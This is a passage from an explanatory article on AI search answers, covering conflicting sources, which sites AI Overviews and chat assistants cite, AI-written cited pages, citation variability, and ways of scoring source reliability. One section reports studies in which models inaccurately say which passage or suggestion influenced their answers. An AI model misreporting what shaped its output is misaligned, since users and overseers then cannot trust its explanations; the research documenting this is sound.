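Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the figure from the source of interest, and c is the average of the other sources. If one source gives a disease's prevalence as 40% and the others average 20%, an estimate of 30% scores 0.5. Averaging can be reasonable when the sources are noisy estimates of the same quantity, as long as the answer labels the result as an average, but it makes no sense for a date or a legal limit.

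The best response depends on why the pages disagree. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) at Google had experts examine search results for 458 questions chosen as likely to produce conflicts. In 115 cases, the pages gave conflicting opinions or research findings, and the researchers recommend presenting each side neutrally. In another 115, the pages answered different versions of the question, so the answer should combine them. Misinformation explained only 5 conflicts. Outdated information explained 62, and in those cases the answer should prioritize the newest figure. By this standard, an answer that gave only October 29 would be fine, because the notice replaces the memo.

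Models often pick one of two conflicting claims without mentioning the conflict, even though they can detect it. When Naphade asked models to identify conflicts, they succeeded about 90% of the time. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts, with no sources named and nothing else in the input to favor either fact. The models had the option "Can't be answered", but eight of them gave it an average probability below 10%.

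Asking the model which page it relied on is not a reliable way to find out. Naphade removed passages one at a time to find the one with the most influence, then asked Llama-3.1-70B to identify it. The model was right for 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine passages. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) found a similar problem in newer models. When a suggestion had influenced the answer, Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged it in only 10% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 17%, and GPT-5.5 in 55%. But GPT-5.5 also credited the suggestion in 23% of the cases where it had made no difference.

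## Which sites end up cited, and how much comes from forums

Google's AI Overviews link to forums and social media far less often than the rest of the results page does. Xu and colleagues found 61,212 links in the 7,583 AI Overviews they collected in spring 2026. Platforms that publish posts with little editing, such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Reddit, supplied 14.2% of those links, compared with 49.9% of the other links on the same pages. Reddit supplied 0.87% of the AI Overview links.

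YouTube was the most cited site, with 5.5% of the links, followed by Wikipedia with 4.4%, Facebook and Instagram with 3.7% each, and USA Today with 2.8%. The researchers did not count Wikipedia as user-generated because its editors enforce shared rules. More than half of the roughly 7,500 cited sites appeared only once in 40 days.

The share from user-generated platforms varied by topic. It was 9.3% for climate and 10.7% for health, but 27.4% for cars and 28.9% for beauty and fashion. The last two figures are rough because they are based on only 186 and 52 links.

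On average, 29.8% of the sites cited in an AI Overview appeared nowhere else on the results page. The extra searches in query fan-out are a likely reason. Only 3.4% of the links to these additional sites led to user-generated platforms, compared with 18.5% of the links to sites that also appeared elsewhere on the page.

### Credibility compared with ordinary results

Xu and colleagues also compared the two sets of links using the 0-to-1 reliability score described earlier. The AI Overview links averaged 0.732 and the other first-page links 0.611. The AI Overview links scored higher in all 19 topics, although in three of them the difference could have been due to chance. Only 60% of the AI Overview links and 49% of the others had scores.

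The size of that gap depends on what counts as the first page. The researchers collected about 32 links per query, half of them from user-generated platforms. A first page usually means about ten results, and few readers look as far down as 32, so the researchers repeated the comparison within each query using only the links nearest the top.

| Ordinary links compared | AI Overview average | Ordinary average | Difference |
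|---|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

The AI Overview average changes slightly from row to row because some queries had no rated links near the top and were excluded. Every difference is statistically significant, but only the last is large in practical terms. The first three search results were, on average, slightly more credible than the sites AI Overviews cite.

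Social media links seem to account for most of the whole-page gap. The researchers also limited the comparison to sites that appear on either of two other rating lists, which probably leave out the big social platforms. The average credibility scores for AI Overviews and ordinary results then both rose to around 0.8, and the gap between them shrank to 0.008 on one list and 0.005 on the other.

### Why other studies find worse sources

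Aral and colleagues found the opposite. In their 2024 and 2025 searches, AI answers linked to significantly fewer high-credibility sites and significantly more low-credibility ones than ordinary results did. They show the size of the difference only in a chart. The AI answers also had relatively more right-leaning and centrist sources, and fewer left-leaning ones.

For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025. They found that ordinary search was more likely than AI Overviews to return government, educational and popular sites, while AI Overviews linked more to sites that Google owns. On politically sensitive and other high-stakes queries, the AI answers relied on less credible sources. AI Overviews were also less likely to cite sites that block Google's AI crawler, even though they could still use those sites'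 pages.

In the most recent of these studies, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from a collection of realistic health conversations in September 2026. They compared the pages each AI Overview cited with the top five ordinary results. The AI Overviews cited only 44.4% of those top results. They favored commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline over academic and government sources such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service.

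Agnoli and colleagues scored individual pages instead of whole sites. They used six yes-or-no criteria, including whether the page names a qualified author, gives references, shows its dates and discloses conflicts of interest. The cited pages scored lower than the ordinary results on four of the six. Software did the scoring, and it agreed with human coders on 84% of judgments in a small pilot.

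There are several possible reasons why Xu and colleagues found better sources in AI Overviews and the others found worse ones.

Aral and colleagues used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and grouped its medium and low ratings together as "low credibility". When Xu and colleagues tried ratings from the same website, AI Overviews were still ahead on the whole page by 0.106, so the choice of database alone can't explain the disagreement. Grouping the ratings might contribute, and so might coverage, since only about a fifth of the sites in Aral and colleagues' data had a rating.

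Improvement over time is not a sufficient explanation either, at least for health. Google could have improved its choice of sources between late 2025 and spring 2026, but Agnoli and colleagues found weaker sources in September 2026.

Xu and colleagues used trending searches, while Aral and colleagues used mostly questions. Trending searches are an unusual sample, since Grossman and colleagues got AI Overviews for 8.1% of trending queries but for 51.5% of a sample meant to represent ordinary use. The mix of queries probably affects the results, but nobody has run both kinds in the same week and scored the results the same way.

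The best-supported explanation is that the studies used different comparison sets. Agnoli and colleagues compared AI Overviews with the top five results, where Xu and colleagues also found a slight disadvantage. Grossman and colleagues' first pages had about nine results each, and Aral and colleagues' were probably similar in length because they came from the same commercial service. None of these sets would have contained the long run of social media links that lowered the average in Xu and colleagues' whole-page comparison.

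The choice of comparison links explains only part of the disagreement, because Xu and colleagues still found the sites cited by AI Overviews slightly more credible than the first ten links. Differences in the queries may explain the rest. On present evidence, the sites AI Overviews cite are more credible than the average link on a crowded results page and about as credible as the top few links, or slightly less so. Their disadvantage against the top few looks clearer for health questions.

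Whether AI Overviews seem to favor big sites also depends on what they are compared with. In Xu and colleagues' data, the 100 most cited sites supplied 57% of AI Overview links and 72% of first-page links, so the AI answers look more varied. But Aral and colleagues found that AI answers linked more often to the world's 1,000 busiest sites and less often to obscure ones. In Xu and colleagues' study, a few huge social platforms supplied much of the first page, so almost any alternative would have looked varied by comparison.

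Some AI answers cite no sources, including 327 of the 3,481 AI Overviews in Agnoli and colleagues' test. The share without citations was 6.4% for questions the researchers classed as low risk and 17.6% for high-risk ones, such as possible emergencies. Questions whose answers had no citations were also much longer on average, and length may be part of the cause. Similarly, Aral and colleagues found that AI answers about Covid showed references 50% of the time, compared with 92% for other subjects.

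### ChatGPT, Perplexity and other assistants

*From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a paper on how brands appear in AI search, summarizes an analysis of more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google systems. The analysis found that each company's systems cited different sources, although all of them concentrated their citations on certain sites. Grossman and colleagues found that even two Google products, AI Overviews and a Gemini model connected to Google Search, shared only 11% of their combined sources for the average query.

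*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, October 2025) tested four chat assistants on misinformation, using 100 claims that fact-checkers had investigated on subjects such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. The researchers put each claim to the assistants in six ways, three as a skeptic checking it and three as a believer looking for confirmation. They then rated the cited sites, leaving out those without a rating.

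| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Chats citing a disinformation site | Social media share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 4.3% |

The second and third columns look very different because GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per chat, so even if only 2% of sources are bad, many chats include at least one. Perplexity cited about six per chat, which partly explains its better record.

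GPT-4o's share of sources rated non-credible was highest on the war in Ukraine, at 4.6%. On this subject, the researchers found about 130 citations of disinformation sites across the four assistants, about three-quarters of them to outlets tied to Russian propaganda. GPT-4o's overall non-credible share rose from 1.8% to 2.7% when the user asked as a believer, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

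GPT-5 switched automatically to a slower "thinking" mode in only 58 of 600 chats. In those chats, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the others, but because the model controlled the switch, the questions may have differed too. All these models are now more than a year old. Fact-checkers had also already written about the claims, which gave the assistants good pages to find. Fact-checking sites made up 16% to 35% of citations, far more than they would for everyday questions.

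### Pages written by AI

Some of the pages that AI assistants cite were written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their websites. They collected 26,266 different cited pages, extracted the text of 19,154, and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated. Pangram flagged about 16% of the pages.

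Copilot had the highest rate, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low. It matches the number of flagged pages divided by all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't extract.

Most of the flagged pages came from little-known sites that each supplied one or two, but some sites seem to consist largely of AI text. The program flagged all 62 cited pages from iere.org and all 41 from biologyinsights.com. It also flagged 44 of 1,078 pages from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers.

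In tests by Allaham and Diakopoulos, the detector correctly classified all 200 texts that people had written before 2022 and all 200 that the researchers had generated with recent models. But it missed about 31% of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of AI-generated pages among those cited, and never flagged human writing as AI-generated, the true share of cited pages that were AI-generated would be about 23%.

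That correction is rough because the researchers assumed that all 105 articles were AI-generated, which they couldn't confirm. The human-written texts also came from before ChatGPT, so the test doesn't show how the detector handles text that people wrote and then polished with AI. It might flag a paper whose English a scientist had corrected with a model, as well as pages from a site that generates thousands of articles. The researchers checked 200 flagged pages for a statement that AI had been used and found none.

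AI-written pages can be accurate, and the study did not check whether these were. But citing one may add less evidence than it seems to. The reader sees an outside source, but a model may have written the page from what it learned in training, without any outside research.

### Why counts of Reddit differ so much

Trade reports often put Reddit's share much higher than the 0.87% that Xu and colleagues found. Aral and colleagues cite one such report when they say that Reddit, Wikipedia or YouTube "dominate" the citations in AI Overviews. Even accurate counts can differ widely if they cover different products or queries, or use different units.

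Reddit's share of citations depends on the product, because assistants treat Reddit differently. In the home internet test described earlier, Gemini cited Reddit far more readily than ChatGPT, which often consulted Reddit threads without citing them. A tool that records every page a model retrieves would therefore report a higher share for Reddit than one that records only the links shown to readers. Reddit's share may also have risen since Xu and colleagues finished collecting data in April 2026, because Google added previews of online discussions to its AI answers just afterward.

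The type of query may matter even more. People choosing an internet provider want to know whether the connection fails in the evening, and forums are full of such complaints. A forum thread is no use to someone looking up a basketball score. Companies that track citations for brands have good reason to test shopping questions, which would tend to favor forums.

The figure for how often a site is cited can change more than tenfold depending on what is counted. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) defines citation share as the number of links to a site divided by all links, and prevalence as the number of answers that link to the site divided by all answers. An answer usually has many links, so prevalence is normally much higher. Some rankings give each site's share among only the most cited sites, which also raises the figure.

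Allaham and Diakopoulos's data shows how far apart these measures can be. Their four assistants cited Reddit 520 times in all, which can be expressed in three ways:

| Way of counting | Reddit's figure |
|---|---|
| Share of all citations | 1.6% |
| Share of citations going to the 25 most cited sites | 6.7% |
| Share of answers with citations that cite Reddit | up to 20% |

The last figure is a maximum because it assumes that no answer cited Reddit more than once. By the same reasoning, the 0.87% in Xu and colleagues' study means that at most 7% of AI Overviews linked to Reddit. Headlines that Reddit appears in a fifth of AI answers and that it supplies under 2% of citations could both be true of the same data.

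### How much the links change between runs

A single search is a poor guide to which sites a system cites, because the same question can bring up different sources minutes later. Sielinski, who works for a company that measures brands' visibility in AI search, sent 200 queries on each of three shopping topics to Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT every day for nine days. To measure how similar two sets of cited sites were, Sielinski used the Jaccard index:

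J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index divides the number of sites that appear in both answers by the number that appear in either. If two answers cite six sites each and have four in common, they cite eight different sites between them, so the index is 4/8, or 0.5. The index ranges from 0, when the answers share no sites, to 1, when they cite the same ones.

Across repeated runs of the same query, the median overlap between the sites cited was about 0.5 for Perplexity, 0.33 to 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.3 for Gemini. Two Gemini answers almost never cited exactly the same set of sites, and 6% to 9% of pairs of SearchGPT answers had no site in common. These figures compare whole sites, and the overlap between individual pages would have been even lower.

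Changes to the web can't explain much of this. Sielinski also repeated the queries about running gear every ten minutes for about four hours, and the links kept changing although the cited pages themselves stayed largely the same. On Gemini, the magazine *Runner's World* received between 5.3% and 7.7% of citations.

Small differences between sites in a citation ranking may be due to chance. In one sample of 200 SearchGPT queries, the technology site Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of citations for running gear and *Runner's World* about 6%. The 95% confidence intervals, or ranges of values reasonably consistent with the sample, were 5.5% to 12.5% for Tom's Guide and 4% to 8% for *Runner's World*. These ranges overlap so much that the sample is weak evidence that Tom's Guide was really ahead.

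AI Overviews also vary. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice, AI Overviews were less consistent than ordinary Google results. In Xu and colleagues' data, when a query brought up AI Overviews on different days, the sets of linked pages overlapped little, with an average Jaccard index of 0.157. That figure reflects both random variation and real change, since these were trending topics and new articles kept appearing.

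The variation affects a reader, or a company checking its own site, more than it affects the large audits. Individual sites moved up and down in Sielinski's data, but the overall pattern of a few sites cited often and a great many cited rarely hardly changed from sample to sample. Random variation also tends to average out over tens of thousands of links, so it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 14.2% and 49.9%.

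### When a forum post is the best evidence

A forum post can be the best source when the question is about experience that no official source has published. For example, a manufacturer may know whether a dishwasher's door latch tends to break after two years but has little reason to say so, and most professional reviewers return the machine after a few weeks. Twenty owners describing the same broken latch are better evidence than either.

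Forums are also useful when readers can easily test the advice. If a post says that holding down two buttons will reset a printer, the reader can find out within a minute whether it works. The poster needs no credentials, and a wrong answer does little harm. The topics where Xu and colleagues found the most user-generated links, such as cars, beauty and shopping, include many questions of these kinds.

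Personal experience is much weaker evidence about rare harms. In the earlier question of how long cooked rice keeps, if one in 500 meals of week-old rice made someone ill (an invented figure), a person who had eaten 50 such meals would have about a 90% chance of never having been ill (0.998^50 ≈ 0.90). That person could truthfully write "I've done this for years and I'm fine". A food safety agency can draw on laboratory tests and outbreak records that no individual has, so its advice is better evidence than a thread full of such replies, even if the thread looks convincing.

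A forum post is also a poor source when an institution decides the answer. The tax office sets the filing deadline, and a post about it is at best a copy that may be out of date. For a drug dose, the official instructions account for risks that another patient may not know about. That patient could still be a good source on how the side effects feel day to day.

Reliability scores mostly don't reflect these distinctions. When a whole site gets one score, the printer fix and the rice advice are rated the same. Agnoli and colleagues' criteria also favor qualified authors and references, which a useful account of living with an illness may lack. A high share of forum links is therefore more worrying in answers about drug doses than about dishwashers.

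A forum post is firsthand evidence only if the person posting had the experience it describes. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 61 of the 520 Reddit pages in Allaham and Diakopoulos's study as AI-generated. Some of those posters may only have used a model to tidy up a true story, but others may have described products they never owned.

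## Scoring the reliability of sources

A reliability score estimates how much readers can trust a source, regardless of how well it matches a question. A search system could use this score to favor a health agency over a careless blog, even when the blog's wording is closer to the query. Google calculates its own site quality score but keeps the details secret, so public research relies on scores from elsewhere. Some come from people who review websites, and others from software that analyzes links or checks how often sources agree.

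### Ratings by experts

NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to rate news sites, scores each site from 0 to 100. According to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, an analyst judges the site on nine pass-or-fail criteria. Avoiding false or egregiously misleading content is worth 22 points, responsible reporting 18 and correcting errors 12.5, while naming authors is worth only 5. NewsGuard asks a site for comment if it seems to fail a criterion, and editors review every rating before publication.

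NewsGuard calls sites that score below 60 unreliable. A site that failed only the two most heavily weighted criteria would score exactly 60 and get the label "Credible with Exceptions".

Media Bias/Fact Check, the rating website that Aral and colleagues used in their audit, rates political bias as well as accuracy. According to its *Methodology*, reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories from each outlet. An outlet's factual rating is based 40% on failed fact checks it hasn't corrected, 25% on sourcing, 25% on transparency and 10% on one-sidedness. A separate credibility rating has a maximum of 10 points: 4 for factual reporting, 3 for low political bias, 2 for high traffic and 1 for having existed at least ten years.

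*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, including these two. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, so the raters broadly agreed on which sites were better. To combine the ratings, the researchers put them on a scale from 0 to 1, estimated each site's missing ratings from the ones it had, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that captured the most variation between sites. This produced scores for 11,520 sites, from 0.00 for Natural News to 1.00 for Reuters. The published scores leave out NewsGuard's ratings because the company restricts their publication.

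| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Common Dreams and Fox News have almost the same combined score, but the raters roughly agree about Fox News and disagree sharply about Common Dreams. A system that uses only the combined score can't account for this difference.

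A cutoff that suits one set of ratings may not suit another. Of the sites rated by the professional fact-checkers, 80% scored below 0.60, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media. Part of the difference comes from which sites each group chose to rate.

### Estimates from links and facts

Expert reviews are slow, and software can cover far more of the web. PageRank, described earlier, scores pages by the links pointing to them, but popular sites can attract many links without being accurate.

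*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google researchers, proposed scoring web sources by the accuracy of the facts they state. Software extracts simple statements from web pages, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". By default, the method starts by assuming that every source is right 80% of the time. It works out the most likely value of each fact from what the sources state, then rescores each source by how likely its facts are to be right. It repeats these two steps until the scores settle. The reasoning is circular, but it can work because many sites state the same facts.

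The extraction software introduced far more errors than the pages contained, so the researchers estimated its errors separately so that they wouldn't count against the pages' scores. They applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted statements and scored about 119 million pages.

The trust scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. The researchers checked 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 15 gossip sites they looked at, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by trust score. Forums often scored low too. On Yahoo Answers, for example, someone wrote that the actress Catherine Zeta-Jones, who was born in Wales, came from New Zealand.

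The method works only for statements that software can extract and compare, and it assumes that each question has one right answer, so it can't assess accounts of personal experience.

Links can still help when combined with other evidence. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict Lin and colleagues' scores from a site's links, its text and how both changed over time. Its data covers more than 40 million sites a month. The best model had an average error of 0.107, compared with 0.162 for earlier methods. That error is about the gap between *The Guardian* (0.75) and the *New York Times* (0.86), which is small enough to separate very good sites from very bad ones but too large to rank similar ones.

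The researchers also trained a model to classify sites as credible or not credible, and it was right 85% of the time. However, most of the labeled sites came from collections made for detecting phishing (fake pages that steal passwords), so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would recognize a careless health site.

### Letting sources vote

Once each source has an estimated accuracy, a system can count the sources' answers as votes and give more weight to the accurate ones. For a yes-or-no question, the equations in Dong and colleagues' simpler model reduce to this weight:

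weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the source is right, and ln is the natural logarithm. The weight is called the log-odds. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, since its answer is no better than a coin toss.

Suppose a health agency that is right 90% of the time answers "no" to a question, and several forum users who are each right 60% of the time answer "yes". The agency's weight is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, and each user's is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

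| Who says "yes" | Total weight for "yes" | Weight for "no" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent users | 2.03 | 2.20 | No |
| Six independent users | 2.43 | 2.20 | Yes |
| One user, copied six times | 0.41 | 2.20 | No |

If "yes" and "no" were equally likely to begin with, the agency has about a 54% chance of being right against five users and 44% against six. Against one post copied six times, the agency's chance is 86%, because the copies add no evidence. A system that mistook the copies for independent posts would give the wrong answer with more confidence than the evidence allows. Dong and colleagues left detecting copied content across billions of sources as an unsolved problem.

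Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a voting system for language models called RA-RAG. Before the system goes into use, it estimates each source's reliability:

1. The system asks a set of factual questions and has the model answer each one separately from each source's documents. If a source has nothing relevant, the model should answer "I don't know".
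2. It groups answers that mean the same thing and takes a vote, at first with equal weights.
3. It scores each source by the share of its answers that matched the winners, ignoring "I don't know".
4. It turns the scores into new weights and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

Each source's vote has a weight of N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources and w is that source's estimated reliability. When a user asks a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant information, and those four then vote on the answer.

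In one of the researchers' examples, the question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Of six sources, three had no answer, two gave November 2018, and one correctly gave November 2017. A simple majority vote would choose 2018. But the system had estimated reliability at 0.26 and 0.32 for the two wrong sources and 0.89 for the correct one. The formula gives the wrong answer a total weight of 1.48 and the right one 4.34.

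When the system consulted only four of 1,000 sources, it answered 76.8% of questions correctly, slightly below the 78.0% it achieved when all 1,000 voted, and it processed 99% less text. However, the researchers had assembled these artificial sources from true and false documents, so the sources didn't copy one another as real websites do.

The researchers also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, close to the scores of 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 from human fact-checking. The method was least accurate on individual claims from the X account, which posted breaking news that few other sources had covered yet. Hwang and colleagues expect similar trouble with specialized topics and warn that a reliable account could be hacked between updates.

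### Filtering and reranking

The simplest way to use a score is to discard every page below a cutoff. Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues (*From Questions to Trust Reports*, 2026) did this in a system that writes reports to help readers judge news articles. For each question about an article, they looked for the three best pages that were relevant and scored at least 0.7 on Lin and colleagues' scale. *The Guardian* passes that cutoff and Fox News doesn't. Sites missing from the list scored 0, the same as Natural News.

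The finished reports did poorly. Human assessors had written questions and answers that a good report should cover, and 9 of the 30 reports scored zero for supporting them. The researchers submitted only one version of the system, so the filter's effect is unknown. They think the evidence they retrieved often only partly addressed the articles' claims.

Reranking is gentler because a low score moves a page down without removing it. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each page's similarity to the question by a reliability prior, a number set in advance for its type of source:

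score = similarity × prior

Suppose forum posts have a prior of 0.5 and health agencies 0.9. A forum post that closely matches the question, with a similarity of 0.82, scores 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41. An agency page with a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63 and ranks higher. No forum post could outrank that page, because even a similarity of 1 would give a score of only 0.5. This weighting is a drawback when firsthand experience is the best evidence.

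Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose their priors by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research down to 0.40 for user-generated content and 0.30 for AI-generated text. They tested the method with ten questions on 120 health documents, including ten misleading ones they had written to match the questions closely. The average number of relevant documents in the top five rose from 2.4 to 3.6.

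Reranking did much less to keep out misleading documents. Their share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, even though every one had a label with a low prior. The share fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. The gain in relevance may be partly due to the collection, since a prior based on source type can raise relevance only if the relevant documents tend to come from favored types.

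The study used ten questions and no test of statistical significance, so it illustrates the method more than it shows that the method would work on the web. The researchers also point out that someone could give a misleading page a trustworthy label. In their test, documents with falsely upgraded labels were harder to push down.

### Giving the scores to the model

A system can also keep all the pages and tell the model how credible each one is. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labeled each document's credibility as high, medium or low. In their tests, the label depended on the document's relevance, how recent it was and, where it mattered, the reliability of its source. A weak result on any of these could lower the label.

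Labels alone had mixed effects. On news questions where three-quarters of the documents were fake, they raised the accuracy of the ChatGPT model of the time from 23% to 41% but lowered that of LLaMA-2-70B from 43% to 28%. The researchers therefore trained smaller models to use the labels. For about 15,000 training examples, GPT-3.5 wrote explanations connecting the correct answer to the labeled documents, and the models were trained on those explanations. A version of Mistral-7B trained this way reached 61% on the same questions, compared with 32% for the original model with the labels alone.

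The labels in this test were more accurate than would be possible in any real system. The researchers had generated the fake articles themselves, so they could identify every fake and give it a low label.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, changed the model's calculations without retraining it. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which controls how strongly each earlier word affects the next step. It has many parallel parts, called heads. Using 100 practice questions with a known false document, the researchers found the heads that contributed most to wrong answers. In those heads, they multiplied the attention on each document's words by a rescaled credibility score:

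rescaled score = (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

In this formula, s is the document's score, and the other two values are the lowest and highest scores among the retrieved documents. The least credible document always gets 0, so the selected heads give it no weight. This is useful when the document is false, but it also happens when every document is good. For example, scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 become 0, 0.5 and 1.

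The researchers tested the method by giving models four Wikipedia passages and one false document. The table shows how often Llama3-8B answered trivia questions correctly. Without the false document, it got 64.3% right.

| Method | With perfect scores | With scores from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore credibility | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| State the scores in the prompt | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Remove low-scoring documents | not tested | 57.7% |
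| Change the attention | 64.4% | 62.2% |

When GPT-3.5 scored the documents, removing the low-scoring ones recovered most of the lost accuracy. Changing the model's attention instead gave accuracy 4.5 percentage points higher than removal. Across all three models and two question sets, this advantage ranged from 1.4 to 4.5 points. With perfect scores, removal would leave only the four good passages, and this model does just as well on those without any change to its attention. Good scores therefore seem to matter more than how they are used.

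Hwang and colleagues object to having a language model produce the reliability scores. Systems retrieve documents because a model's own knowledge is limited, so using that knowledge to judge the documents partly defeats the purpose of retrieval. The models in both experiments are several generations old, and newer ones may respond better to plain labels.

### One score for many pages and topics

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a single score for a whole site ignores differences between its pages. For instance, low-rated sites often republish accurate stories from agencies such as the Associated Press. The researchers defend site scores as a compromise because checking every article would take too much time and money.

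Smaller units than a whole site can be scored, but there is often too little evidence. Dong and colleagues scored individual pages where they could, but 74% of the pages in their data yielded fewer than five statements. When a page had too few, they pooled it with others from the same site. An AI search system could similarly start with the site's score and adjust it when a page provides enough evidence of its own.

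Missing scores are a bigger practical problem, and they affected many of the links in Xu and colleagues' audit. Microsoft, which shows NewsGuard ratings in a search tool for students, tells users that an unrated site isn't necessarily bad and may just have a small audience. Giving unrated sites a score of zero, as Alwasiak and colleagues' filter does, treats missing information as proof of unreliability. A middle score would be fairer, but new spam sites would get it too. Predicted scores like Kondrup and colleagues' could cover some unrated sites, but they are probably least accurate for new sites, which have few links and little history.

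Expertise also varies by topic. A medical journal may be excellent on vaccines but no better than a blog when it covers tax law, and a newspaper's corrections policy doesn't show whether its staff understand statistics. The obvious solution is to give each source a separate score for each topic. RA-RAG could in principle produce a score for one topic if all its test questions came from that field.

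But splitting the evidence by topic makes each estimate less certain. If a site gets 90 of 100 checked facts right, its true accuracy is probably between 83% and 94%. If those facts are spread evenly over ten topics and the site gets nine of ten right on one topic, its accuracy on that topic is probably between 60% and 98%. Its weight in the log-odds vote could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.9. Topic scores are therefore most practical for large sites and broad subjects.

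### Political bias and large publishers

Critics of Media Bias/Fact Check point to the number of sites it rates low on each side of politics. In July 2026, its *About This Data* listed 1,231 right-leaning sources with low credibility and 527 left-leaning ones. The organization says this is because people submit more right-leaning sites for review, and many of these belong to networks that imitate local news or promote false claims about science.

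The larger number of submissions can't fully explain the gap. The site lists 4,172 sources as right or right-center and 3,206 as left or left-center, so the low-credibility counts equal about 30% of the first total and 16% of the second. These percentages are rough because the low-credibility counts also include sites nearer the center. The remaining gap could reflect a real difference in accuracy, bias among the raters, or both, and the counts alone don't show which.

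NewsGuard argues that its criteria are apolitical, since a site can correct its errors whatever its politics. This argument is convincing for the criteria on corrections and ownership, but less so for the one with the most points, which depends on NewsGuard's judgment of what is false or seriously misleading. Using several raters gives some protection against one rater's bias. The study *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* used both NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check so that its results wouldn't depend on one organization's definition. But Lin and colleagues warn that combining ratings can't remove a bias that all the raters share.

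A search system can avoid reliability scores that include political position. In its credibility rating, Media Bias/Fact Check gives outlets it places on the left or right 1 point for bias and centrist outlets 3, even if their factual records are identical. Its separate factual rating is better for judging accuracy, although one-sidedness still makes up a tenth of that score.

The credibility rating also favors large publishers. Two outlets with a "High" factual rating and a clear political position each get 3 points for facts and 1 for bias. If one is new and has few readers, its total is 4, or medium credibility, while an outlet with high traffic that is more than ten years old gets 7, or high credibility. NewsGuard gives no points for size, but it normally expects at least one published correction a year, which could count against a careful site that publishes little.

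Updating the priors automatically could widen the gap between high- and low-rated source types. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon adjusted their priors after each question, using simulated feedback. The prior for government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995, but the priors for blogs and user-generated content stayed the same because the system never retrieved these sources in the top five. A source type that starts with a low prior may therefore never be retrieved highly enough for its prior to rise.

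Scores based on accuracy could help small publishers. Most of the sites that Dong and colleagues confirmed as trustworthy had low PageRanks, so a system that relied on links alone would have tended to overlook them.

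## Whether the cited page supports the claim

A reliability score can't show whether a page contains the claim that links to it. The way the software attaches links affects how often the claim is missing from the cited page.

### How links get attached

In one common design, the model writes its own citations. The software numbers the retrieved pages in the model's input, and the model generates a page's number after a sentence just as it generates words. Web Guide, a Google experiment that groups search results by theme and summarizes them, appears to work this way. According to *What Google reads, shows and hides in its AI answers* (2026), an analysis by the search marketing agency RESONEO, every document Web Guide reads has a number, and the citations in Web Guide's text point to those numbers.

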